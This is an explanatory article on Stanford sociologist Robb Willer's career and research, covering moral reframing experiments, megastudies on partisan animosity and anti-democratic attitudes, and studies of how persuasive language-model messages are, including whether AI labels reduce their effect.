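# Robb Willer's Career and Research on Polarization, Persuasion and Language Models

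## Career, posts and moral reframing

Robb Willer is an American sociologist and social psychologist at Stanford University. He runs experiments on what changes people's political attitudes, and much of his work concerns whether Americans on opposite sides of politics can persuade, or at least tolerate, one another. With Matthew Feinberg, a former member of his lab who is now at the University of Toronto, he developed moral reframing, the practice of arguing for a position in terms of the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. He later led very large experiments on hostility between the two main parties. More recently he has studied large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. He tests how well they persuade people and predict the results of experiments.

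### Education, posts and labs

Willer earned a BA in sociology from the University of Iowa in 1999 and a PhD in sociology from Cornell University in 2006. He then went directly to the University of California, Berkeley. According to his archived CV, he was an assistant professor there until 2012 and an associate professor for another year, and he directed the Laboratory for Social Research from 2006 to 2013. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2013. His lab moved there that February, according to the Politics and Social Change Lab's *Lab News*.

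Willer is now a sociology professor at Stanford and also holds courtesy appointments in psychology and organizational behavior. His Stanford profile, *Robb Willer*, also lists him as director of the Politics and Social Change Lab and the AI for Public Benefit Lab, and as co-director of the Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. He has held several fellowships at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. According to the center's profile of him, also titled *Robb Willer*, he has consulted for the Gates Foundation, the AFL-CIO labor federation, the Department of Justice and two presidential campaigns.

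The Politics and Social Change Lab was for years called the Polarization and Social Change Lab, and Krebs introduced Willer as its director in a 2020 interview, *How Can I Convince You*. The name changed in about 2025. By that autumn the lab was using the new name on Bluesky, while Willer's own profile there still had the old one. The lab's news timeline doesn't mention the change, so a closer date is hard to give. The AI for Public Benefit Lab's website gives no founding date, but the lab probably opened in 2025 or early 2026, because CASBS still called it "new" in a profile that mentions Willer's 2026 award.

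Willer won a Guggenheim Fellowship, which funds mid-career scholars and artists. Stanford University's *Five Stanford scholars awarded Guggenheim Fellowship* (2026) announced the award in April. He plans to use it to study political coalitions, particularly how groups that share some goals but not all their values come to work together. He said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford sociologist wins Guggenheim Fellowship to study political coalition building* (2026) that the project is neither specifically about AI nor a direct continuation of his work on polarization.

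His early research was about how groups hold together, and most of it involved concern for reputation. With Michael Macy and others, he studied why people enforce norms they privately dislike, first with a computer model (2005) and then in laboratory experiments (2009). They concluded that people who have gone along with a crowd may criticize a dissenter to look sincere. In another 2009 paper, which grew out of his dissertation, he argued that groups solve free riding partly by rewarding generous members with status. Members who gave up more for the group earned more respect, which encouraged them to keep giving. He also studied threatened masculinity. Men whose masculinity the experimenters had questioned expressed more support for war and more interest in buying an SUV. Willer and three colleagues published the full set of studies in 2013, the same year as his first paper with Feinberg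 on moral reframing.

### How moral reframing works

Moral reframing is based on moral foundations theory, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues sort moral concerns into five groups: care for others and protection from harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. In surveys, American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives more strongly endorse loyalty, authority and purity. These are differences of degree, and a conservative who cares about purity may care even more about suffering, so a person's party is only a rough guide to what will persuade them.

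Feinberg and Willer also claim that people argue from their own values even when trying to win over the other side. One reason is that they don't notice that the other side's values differ. They may also not want to make an argument they don't believe. "Moral reframing is not intuitive to people," Willer told Stanford University (2015). As a result, each side hears arguments based on concerns it ranks lower and finds them easy to dismiss.

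To reframe a message, a writer keeps the position but changes the reason for it, linking the position to a value the audience holds strongly and using the vocabulary of that value. Willer used climate change as an example in an interview republished by Stanford PACS (2020), the university's philanthropy center. An advocate speaking to conservatives could appeal to national traditions of conservation and respect for the land, or to the need to protect pure and sacred habitats from pollution.

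### The 2013 experiment on environmental attitudes

Feinberg and Willer (2013) ran the first test in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*. They first checked whether the environment is a moral issue for liberals in a way that it isn't for conservatives. In a study of 187 people, the more liberal participants judged a man less moral if he threw a plastic bottle in the garbage than if he recycled it (3.59 against 4.54 on a six-point scale). The more conservative participants made no clear distinction. Among 476 undergraduates, liberals were also more likely to give moral reasons for their views on the environment, though the correlation was only 0.14. (A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.) Assistants then rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment. Harm and care was the most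 prominent moral theme in both, which fits the idea that environmentalists mostly speak to liberals, though fairness was not far behind in the opinion pieces.

The last of the five studies was a survey experiment. Feinberg and Willer recruited 308 people through Craigslist, a classified-ads website, and a computer randomly assigned each of them one of three texts to read. The first described the destruction people cause to the environment and urged readers to protect it. The second described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it, with pictures that included a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of garbage. The third was a history of neckties. Everyone then answered questions about the environment. Because the texts were assigned at random, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the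 texts.

That difference is the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between people given a treatment and people in a comparison group. Its size depends on the comparison group. The more conservative participants scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes after the purity text than after the harm text, but only 0.39 points higher than after the necktie text. The smaller number better measures the purity text's effect because the necktie text made no argument. Support for environmental laws was 0.29 points higher after the purity text than after the necktie text, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .07, when the threshold is .05).

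Liberals gave similar answers whichever text they had read. Among readers of the purity text, Feinberg and Willer detected no gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes or views on environmental laws, though a gap remained in belief in global warming. They also found that the purity text aroused more disgust, especially in conservatives, and that this disgust accounted for part of the text's effect.

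This is a promising result from a small study, with about 100 people per text. The sample leaned left, averaging 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The figures above for conservatives are estimates for a person one standard deviation to the right of that average, at about 4.4, which is barely past the midpoint. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about committed conservatives, the people an environmental campaigner would most like to reach.

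The paper also doesn't report preregistration, which means publicly recording a study's questions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Few psychologists preregistered their studies at the time. Researchers who can choose among several outcomes and analyses will sometimes find an effect by luck, and a public plan shows which test they originally meant to run. Willer now argues for preregistration "where appropriate", along with replication and open data. He told The Stanford Daily that research which might affect other people's welfare calls for more care about bias.

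### The 2015 experiments

Feinberg and Willer followed up in 2015 with six studies that covered issues beyond the environment and included liberal audiences as well as conservative ones. The first two tested the claim that people argue from their own values. The researchers asked 93 liberals who favored same-sex marriage to write a few sentences to convince conservatives, with a chance at a $50 bonus if they succeeded. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly, while 74% appealed to liberal values. Some (34%) wrote something that went against conservative values, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favor of making English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values and 70% to conservative ones.

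People recognize a reframed argument more readily than they produce one. In a follow-up, the researchers showed new participants two ready-made arguments, and 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side. Of those who picked it, 20% of the liberals and 6% of the conservatives said they still wouldn't use it.

The other four studies were survey experiments. Each tested an argument that used one side's values to support a position that side usually opposes. The last column of the table gives the gain in support among the target audience, on a five-point scale.

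| Position | Audience | Reframed argument | Compared with | Total sample | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Fairness argument | 258 | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people rise | Loyalty and authority argument | 306 | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | 261 | 0.58 |
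| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | The same loyalty argument | Article on skiing | 261 | 0.52 |
| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Article on neckties | 278 | 0.42 |

Half a point on a five-point scale is a large effect for one short article. The effect also went in the same direction on four quite different issues, which is stronger evidence than any single experiment. But several of the results were only just statistically significant. In the health care experiment, the effect on support for the Affordable Care Act was significant (p = .032) and the effect on support for universal health care was not (p = .066), although Stanford University reported at the time that the better-fitting messages were significantly more persuasive in all cases. Small samples with results this close to the threshold tend to overstate the size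 of an effect. The samples also leaned left again, so the "conservatives" scored only about 4.7 and 4.9 on the seven-point scale, while the liberals in the other two experiments scored about 2 and were clearly liberal.

The same-sex marriage experiment is the most informative of the four because only it had both a neutral group, which read about skiing, and a group that read the usual argument for the position, which was based on fairness. Conservatives who read the fairness argument supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read about skiing, and those who read the loyalty argument supported it more than either group. The loyalty argument therefore did more than avoid annoying conservatives; it raised their support. It may be less effective than the fairness argument among liberals. Liberals who read the loyalty argument supported same-sex marriage somewhat less than those who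 read the fairness argument, though neither group differed reliably from the liberals who read about skiing.

### Later evidence

Other researchers took up the idea, and Feinberg and Willer reviewed the results in *Moral reframing* (2019). It is a narrative review by the technique's inventors, so it doesn't give an independent estimate of how well reframing works on average. Most of the supporting studies it covers apply the idea to a new issue rather than exactly repeating an earlier experiment. For example, in a representative sample of Californian voters, Irene Bloemraad and colleagues found that appeals to family unity were the only arguments for giving undocumented immigrants legal status that moved conservatives.

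In the most useful of these studies, Joshua Kalla, Adam Levine and David Broockman worked with canvassers who argued for abortion rights door to door. The canvassers drew out a moral value from each resident early in the conversation, and their appeals persuaded people when framed in terms of that value. This method avoids guessing people's values from their party, and the study shows an effect outside an online questionnaire.

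Moral reframing has not always worked. Feinberg and Willer cite three papers with inconsistent results, one of which they co-wrote. They suggest that a message can fail because it links the position to the value too weakly, or because other arguments drown out the moral one. They had already proposed in 2015 that an earlier study by Martin Day and colleagues gave mixed results because its messages were only a sentence long. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and if any message that fails can be called badly built, no failure can count against the theory. A better test would have judges rate the messages and predict which ones will work before they are tried. It would also help to compare many messages on the same people and the same questions, as Willer's later megastudy of climate messages did.

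There is also disagreement about why reframing works when it does. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, calls the 2013 argument "brilliant" but suggests that its foundations may be weak. If the evidence for cultural differences in moral psychology is poor and the theoretical case for reframing is flawed, the technique's apparent success is hard to explain. Feinberg and Willer's explanation is that people accept arguments that fit their convictions. In the same-sex marriage experiment, conservatives said that the loyalty article resonated more with their values, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of its advantage. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since people may also say that an article fits their values because it has persuaded them.

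Reframed arguments may instead persuade because readers assume the author belongs to their own group. Feinberg and Willer raised this possibility in 2013, and Christopher Wolsko and colleagues later found that it explained much of the effect of reframed environmental appeals on conservatives. If it explained the whole effect, reframing would fail whenever the audience knew that the speaker belonged to the other side. The best evidence against that is a preregistered, nationally representative experiment that Willer ran with Jan Voelkel in 2019. Conservatives gave more support to a Democratic presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform when he spoke of patriotism and tradition than when he spoke of social justice. So an opponent can reframe successfully, at least when the audience has no strong feelings about that person. Feinberg and Willer expect the technique to fail when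 the audience detests the speaker, and give the example of Donald Trump making a fairness argument to liberals.

Reframing can also reduce people's support for a candidate from their own side. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (2017), Voelkel and Feinberg gave participants different reasons to oppose Trump. Conservatives given the argument that he was disloyal for avoiding the Vietnam draft supported him less than those given the argument that he was prejudiced.

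Much less is known about how long the effects last. In their 2013 and 2015 studies, Feinberg and Willer measured attitudes right after people finished reading. The main exception in this literature is a 2013 study of recycling by Blair Kidwell, Adam Farmer and David Hardesty, who found that messages built on conservative values still had an effect over 14 weeks. That is encouraging, but recycling is a household habit, while people hear arguments against their views on abortion or immigration every day.

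Moral arguments may also make polarization harder to reduce. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, using messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and nonmoral arguments persuaded people. But the moral ones also led people to see the issue in more moral terms, which can make them less willing to compromise, while the nonmoral ones led people to see it in less moral terms. Neither technology was a settled partisan issue, so the result may not apply to abortion or climate change. Still, a campaigner who cares more about reaching a compromise than changing minds might do better with a nonmoral argument, such as one about costs.

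Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* asked 249 American liberals whether they would want to use the technique. Some supported using a reframed message because they thought it would work, while others opposed it because they worried about integrity. This fits the minority in 2015 who recognized the more persuasive argument but still declined to send it.

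## Megastudies on partisan animosity and support for democracy

Treatments tested in separate small experiments are hard to rank. Suppose one message gains half a point among 260 people from one website, and another gains a quarter of a point among 300 people from somewhere else. The first message may be better, but differences in the people, the questions or the comparison texts could also explain the gap. A megastudy tests many treatments in one large experiment, with the same control group and outcomes, so researchers can compare them directly. They also report all the results together, including the failures.

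Megastudies are expensive because each treatment needs its own large group of participants. All the treatments must also fit one format, usually a short task a person can do alone at a screen, which rules out a weekend of discussion or a year of civics classes. Most treatments also combine several ingredients, so a ranking may show which video worked best but not which part of it mattered.

### The Strengthening Democracy Challenge

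In 2021 a team led by Willer invited academics and activists to propose ways to reduce partisan animosity (dislike and distrust of supporters of the opposing party), support for undemocratic practices, and support for partisan violence. The team offered authorship and cash prizes, and 419 people in 17 countries sent in 252 ideas. With help from 29 experts, the team chose 25 to test, 18 of which had not appeared in earlier research. Willer explained in an interview with Grossmann, *How to Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2023), that each had to take less than eight minutes.

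Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They recruited 32,059 Democrats and Republicans from online panels, using quotas to match each party's supporters on key demographics. The main control group had about 5,600 people and each treatment had roughly 1,000, ten times as many as in Feinberg and Willer's first experiment on environmental messages. People who join online panels may differ from other Americans in ways that quotas don't correct.

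The team preregistered three main outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure support for undemocratic practices, for example, the team asked whether the participant's own party should refuse to accept the results of elections it loses. The last column of the table covers only the treatments that the team retested about two weeks later.

| Outcome | Control group average | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction (points) | Share of the effect left after two weeks |
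|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 | 53% |

The treatment that reduced animosity most was a video in which pairs of British people with opposing politics got to know and like each other. Another treatment reduced it nearly as much, by 10.2 points. It was a text arguing that the news media stoke division to win audiences, and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of it. Showing people how much the parties agree on policy lowered animosity by a little over 3 points. Teaching them about moral foundations theory, the basis of moral reframing, lowered it by 5.1 points, which was about average.

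A different kind of treatment was best at reducing support for undemocratic practices. Participants guessed how many supporters of the other party would back various undemocratic actions, then saw survey data showing that few would. This lowered their own support for such practices by 5.8 points and their support for violence by 1.6 points. One plausible reason is that people excuse rule-breaking by their own side when they expect it from the other.

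The 25 treatments lowered animosity by 5.0 points on average. Voelkel and colleagues compare this with the 21.9-point rise in partisans' hostility toward the other party between 1978 and 2016, so the average treatment undid about eight years of the increase. The comparison gives a sense of scale but overstates the treatments' impact because, unlike the historical increase, most of their effects didn't last.

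Two weeks later, the team surveyed 8,644 of the participants again. It retested ten of the treatments that had lowered animosity, including the seven strongest, and six still had a significant effect. The team also retested ten initial effects on support for undemocratic practices or violence, and only one lasted. The 53% in the table is less encouraging than it looks because the initial effect was only 2 or 3 points.

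Another weakness is the reliance on self-reports, since people can say they feel warmer toward the other party without treating its supporters any differently. As a partial check, the team gave each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. The control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents, or 4.4% of the money. The treatments that most improved people's stated feelings also tended to make them most generous (r = 0.83). This is good evidence that the change in feelings was real, though the stakes were tiny and participants made the choice in the same session as the treatment. The team had no similar check on anti-democratic attitudes, and it is hard to see how a survey could provide one.

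Other researchers have found similarly modest, fading effects. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found that they reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, an effect that decayed within two weeks. In two large experiments, they found that giving people several treatments at once or repeating treatments over time did not make the effects substantially larger or more durable. However, in another survey experiment, three brief treatments spread over a week reduced animosity for at least a month, including toward a specific person the participant knew.

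Voelkel and colleagues wanted to learn which general strategies work, so that politicians, schools or the designers of social media feeds could apply them more strongly and more often. They did not expect one short online exercise to have large and lasting effects. Using a megastudy to find such strategies is reasonable, but it assumes that those that work best in a single sitting will also work best when people encounter them repeatedly in daily life. The booster experiment is a reason to doubt that repetition alone will help much.

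### Animosity and anti-democratic attitudes

Many researchers and activists have tried to reduce partisan animosity partly because they assumed this would strengthen people's commitment to democracy. Willer's group had already found evidence against this assumption. In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2022), Voelkel, Chu and colleagues tested three established treatments on a total of 8,385 people. One exercise asked participants to think of a friend from the opposing party, and another corrected exaggerated beliefs about how extreme the other side's views are. Both reduced animosity, but as Scientific American reported, neither made people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates, sacrifice democratic principles or support political violence.

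Three treatments are few, and stronger ones might have had wider effects. The Challenge was a better test because the team could check whether, across 25 treatments, those that reduced animosity more also reduced anti-democratic attitudes more. The correlation was 0.25 for support for undemocratic practices and -0.02 for support for partisan violence. With only 25 treatments, these estimates are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the first could be anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.6, so a moderate link between animosity and support for undemocratic practices remains possible. A strong link between animosity and support for violence looks unlikely.

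Some treatments improved one outcome but worsened another. The "exhausted majority" text, one of the best at reducing animosity, increased support for undemocratic practices. So did an exercise in which people wrote about someone from the other party whom they liked and respected. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed ended with scenes from the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been reacting to the Capitol footage, since many Republicans see the riot as a legitimate protest.

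One important exception was that treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates from the participant's own party (r = 0.56). The team suggests that abandoning such a candidate helps the other party win, which is easier to accept if you dislike that party less. This is plausible, though they proposed it after seeing the results. It could also explain why the earlier experiments found nothing, since their treatments had smaller effects on animosity. Even so, the two treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic candidates, the correction of beliefs about the other party and the video on democratic collapse, don't seem to have worked mainly by reducing animosity.

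Votes for such candidates are an important part of Willer's case for studying the public. He told the University of Utah that politicians who break democratic rules need to "face consequences with voters", above all with those who normally back their party. Partisans in the control group were more willing to vote for candidates who had engaged in undemocratic practices (an average of 52.5) than to support the practices themselves (26.5).

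Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) reviewed the research in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* and found continuing disagreement about whether animosity harms democracy. Two of the three have worked with Willer, so the debate is as much among collaborators as between rival camps. Tech Policy Press raised a moral objection to reducing animosity when introducing a 2022 interview with Voelkel, which is that some animosity is deserved, for instance toward a group that wants to take away your right to vote. The Challenge can't settle who deserves hostility, but its results weaken the reply that people should give up their hostility for the sake of democracy, because giving it up may do little for democracy.

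### What experts predicted

98 academics and 51 practitioners who work on polarization forecast the Challenge's results. Both groups expected treatments that reduced animosity to reduce anti-democratic attitudes too, with correlations of about 0.5. They were wrong about support for violence and probably too confident about support for undemocratic practices. They also underestimated how many treatments would reduce animosity.

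In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) compared how well academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted which treatments would work. Both groups of experts did better than the public. Practitioners correctly identified more of the treatments that worked (higher sensitivity), while academics correctly dismissed more of those that didn't (higher specificity).

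Neither kind of accuracy is enough by itself. Someone who predicts that every treatment will work will identify all the effective ones without having any skill. Which group to trust depends on how often treatments succeed and how serious a mistake would be. Predicting success was usually right about partisan animosity, which 23 of the 25 treatments reduced, but would usually have been wrong about support for partisan violence, which only five reduced. A funder with money for one expensive program might prefer a skeptical academic's advice, while one choosing ideas for a cheap pilot has more reason to listen to practitioners, who are less likely to reject a good idea.

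### The climate message megastudy

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used the same method to test the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change, in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. A registered report gives stronger protection against bias than ordinary preregistration, because a journal reviews the plan for the study and agrees to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. *Nature Climate Change* accepted this plan in principle in August 2023 and published the paper in January 2026.

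The team first ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants in total, and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. It then tested all ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several of the preregistered attitudes, by one to four percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes, whereas in the Challenge the change in attitudes carried over to what people did with money.

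One of the messages used moral reframing. It appealed to the need to protect the purity of American land, much like the text that Feinberg and Willer tested in 2013, and Feinberg co-authored the new study. A summary by ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian project against misinformation, described this message as having a "large positive effect", although the most successful messaging stressed the scientific consensus on climate change and warned readers about attempts to cast doubt on it. The effect was large relative to those of the other messages. Feinberg and Willer's 2015 experiments typically found gains of half a point on a five-point scale, equal to about 12 points out of 100, or three times the biggest effects in the climate megastudy. The 2015 experiments covered other issues, but one would expect such a gap if small studies had overstated the technique's effect.

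The results by party fit the theory less well. It predicts that a purity message will move conservatives more than liberals, but Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little by party, which they describe as inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages. An appeal to purity may be a decent argument for most people. If so, campaigners can still use it, with less worry about sending it to the wrong audience, but Feinberg and Willer's explanation of why it works needs revising.

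### The governors' field experiment

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood concluded that lasting change will probably require attention to political elites and the incentives that reward them for conflict. In Olson's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood added that schools should teach civil discourse. Willer's team largely agrees that lasting change needs more than short treatments, and Willer has tested one way of involving elites, having politicians deliver the message themselves.

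The idea came partly from the Challenge. One of its 25 treatments was a 2020 advertisement in which Spencer Cox and Chris Peterson, the rival candidates for governor of Utah, promised to respect the result of their election. The advertisement reduced support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for partisan violence by 2.0. Cox won, and as chair of the National Governors Association in 2023-24 he launched "Disagree Better", a campaign of similar advertisements featuring leaders from both parties. The campaign continues as an independent nonprofit, according to the National Governors Association's *Dignity and Respect, Not Division*.

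Willer, Chagai Weiss and Donald Green first tested the campaign in a survey experiment with 6,500 people. Half watched three of the advertisements, about 90 seconds of video according to the Standard-Examiner, and the other half watched nonpolitical public service announcements. The first group showed less partisan animosity, more openness to conversation and more support for bipartisanship. They also thought better of the governors, and this held among primary voters and people at both political extremes. Cox told Deseret News (2024) that this was "scientific proof" that candidates can win elections with such a message. That goes well beyond the evidence, because nobody in the study chose between two candidates attacking each other. Willer suggested that the governors benefited because the approach was unusual, in which case the benefit would shrink if many politicians copied it.

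The three researchers then tested the campaign outside the survey setting in *Politicians' Bipartisan Appeals to Civility and Partisan Divides*. The *American Journal of Political Science* has accepted the paper under the title *Can Politicians Bridge Partisan Divides?*, and Green's CV (2026) lists it as in press. The researchers used addressable television advertising, which lets an advertiser show different commercials to different households. For two weeks, they targeted the advertisements at people drawn from a pool of more than 8,700 survey respondents, who later answered what looked like an unrelated survey. Those assigned to see the campaign were more likely to engage in bipartisan behaviors and said they were more open to conversations with political opponents. But their partisan animosity did not fall, and they were no more supportive of cooperation between the parties' politicians.

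This is a more realistic test than anything in the Challenge, because people saw the advertisements at home, among other commercials, and had little reason to connect them with the survey. The failure to reduce animosity therefore casts some doubt on the earlier results. Participants in the survey experiment may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or their feelings may have changed only briefly. Some people in the field experiment may also have ignored the advertisements, which would make any effect harder to detect. The gain in bipartisan behavior is more encouraging because it suggests that politicians can get people to talk across party lines without first making them like each other.

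## Experiments on political persuasion by language models

In late 2022, as ChatGPT was being released, Willer and his colleagues began testing whether messages written by LLMs can change people's minds. LLMs let a campaign produce thousands of versions of a message for almost nothing, so a message that shifts opinion by only a point or two matters more than it did before.

### The first experiments

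The team ran three preregistered survey experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The results came out in July 2025, in Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. The first experiment was about banning smoking in public places and the second about banning assault weapons. In both, a computer randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

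- **LLM:** a message by the model, which the team had simply asked for 200 to 250 words that could persuade a reader to support the ban.
- **Human:** a message by an online survey participant who favored the ban. These writers got the same instructions, and the most persuasive one won $100.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** an LLM message that another participant had picked as the most persuasive of five.
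- **Control:** a text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

The third experiment had only the LLM and control conditions. It covered a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The table shows how many points each kind of message added, compared with the control text.

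| Policy | Participants | LLM | Human | Human-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | 1,610 | 3.15 | Not tested | Not tested |

All of these effects are small but statistically significant. The LLM and human messages did about equally well, but this doesn't prove they were equally persuasive. For the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a human advantage of 1.6 points to an LLM advantage of 2.1. Either gap would matter, because the messages themselves added only about 3.5 points. Having a person pick the best of five LLM messages may have added 0.94 points across the two experiments, but this result narrowly missed significance.

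In the second experiment, 94.4% of those who read an LLM message thought a person had written it. Readers still rated the LLM authors as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human authors as more inclined to tell stories. The texts did differ in these ways. People often wrote in the first person about their own experience, while the LLMs almost never used "I".

Bai and colleagues suggest that the LLM messages persuaded people through facts, logic and a calm tone, and the human ones through originality and storytelling. They advise caution because they did not vary these qualities experimentally. The ratings may also be a result of persuasion rather than its cause, as in Feinberg and Willer's same-sex marriage experiment.

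Both the LLM and the human messages worked better on people who identified more strongly as Democrats. But Democrats tend to favor most of these policies, and the team tested no arguments for conservative ones. The result may therefore be due more to the choice of policies than to Democrats being easier to persuade.

Two other limits matter more. The human writers were lay people, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that political consultants might have written more persuasive messages than the models did. The models are also very old by the field's standards. The team argued that its results would probably hold for GPT-4, which wrote similar text when given the same prompt. That may be right for a single short message, but newer models can also respond to a reader's objections.

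### Newer models against expert persuaders

Until recently, most comparisons found LLMs and people about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the first two experiments by Willer's team. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, but results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

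By 2026 AI had become much more persuasive than people, at least in text conversations. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Practicing against the AI did not close the gap. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers did, by an average of almost 15 pence out of a £1 bonus.

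The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, which fits the earlier finding that readers saw LLM authors as well informed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

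Most of the effect faded, as it did in Willer's megastudy of partisan animosity. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The AI's remaining effect is still notable so long after one conversation, and is about as large as the immediate effect of the LLM messages on support for an assault weapons ban in 2022.

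In text conversations, LLMs are now more persuasive than lay people, and experts can no longer be expected to beat them. The evidence on single messages is less clear, because the AI lost its advantage when it had to be brief.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Previous research had suggested that LLMs were no more persuasive than standard campaign methods. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

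Persuading people in an experiment is still easier than persuading voters in an election, because a campaign must first get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it when comparing the costs of chatbots and ordinary campaigning. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part, and their conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a campaign's chatbot.

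Personalization has had less effect than many people feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to try to change 1,862 people's opinions about immigration and 1,819 people's opinions about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to information they had given about themselves. A third group argued with the model for six turns, and a fourth had a conversation in which the model encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds. All four approaches shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

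The tailoring result is relevant to moral reframing and agrees with the party results in the climate megastudy. But a model working from a short questionnaire may tailor badly, so the result is weak evidence against reframing done well. The conversation result looks more dated. Argyle and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2024, and the conversations in Hackenburg's experiments had much larger effects, though the issues and participants were also different.

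### AI labels and regulation

A common proposal for dealing with AI persuasion is to label text written by AI. The European Union's AI Act includes labeling requirements, and members of the US Congress introduced two labeling bills in 2023. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani et al., 2026), Willer and six colleagues tested whether a label would make people harder to persuade.

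In July 2024, Willer's team recruited 1,601 Americans for a preregistered survey experiment. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o, with any factual errors corrected, on one of four issues: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. The team told one group that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and showed a third group no label. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it.

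Support for the position in the message rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. In a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues reported average rises of 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

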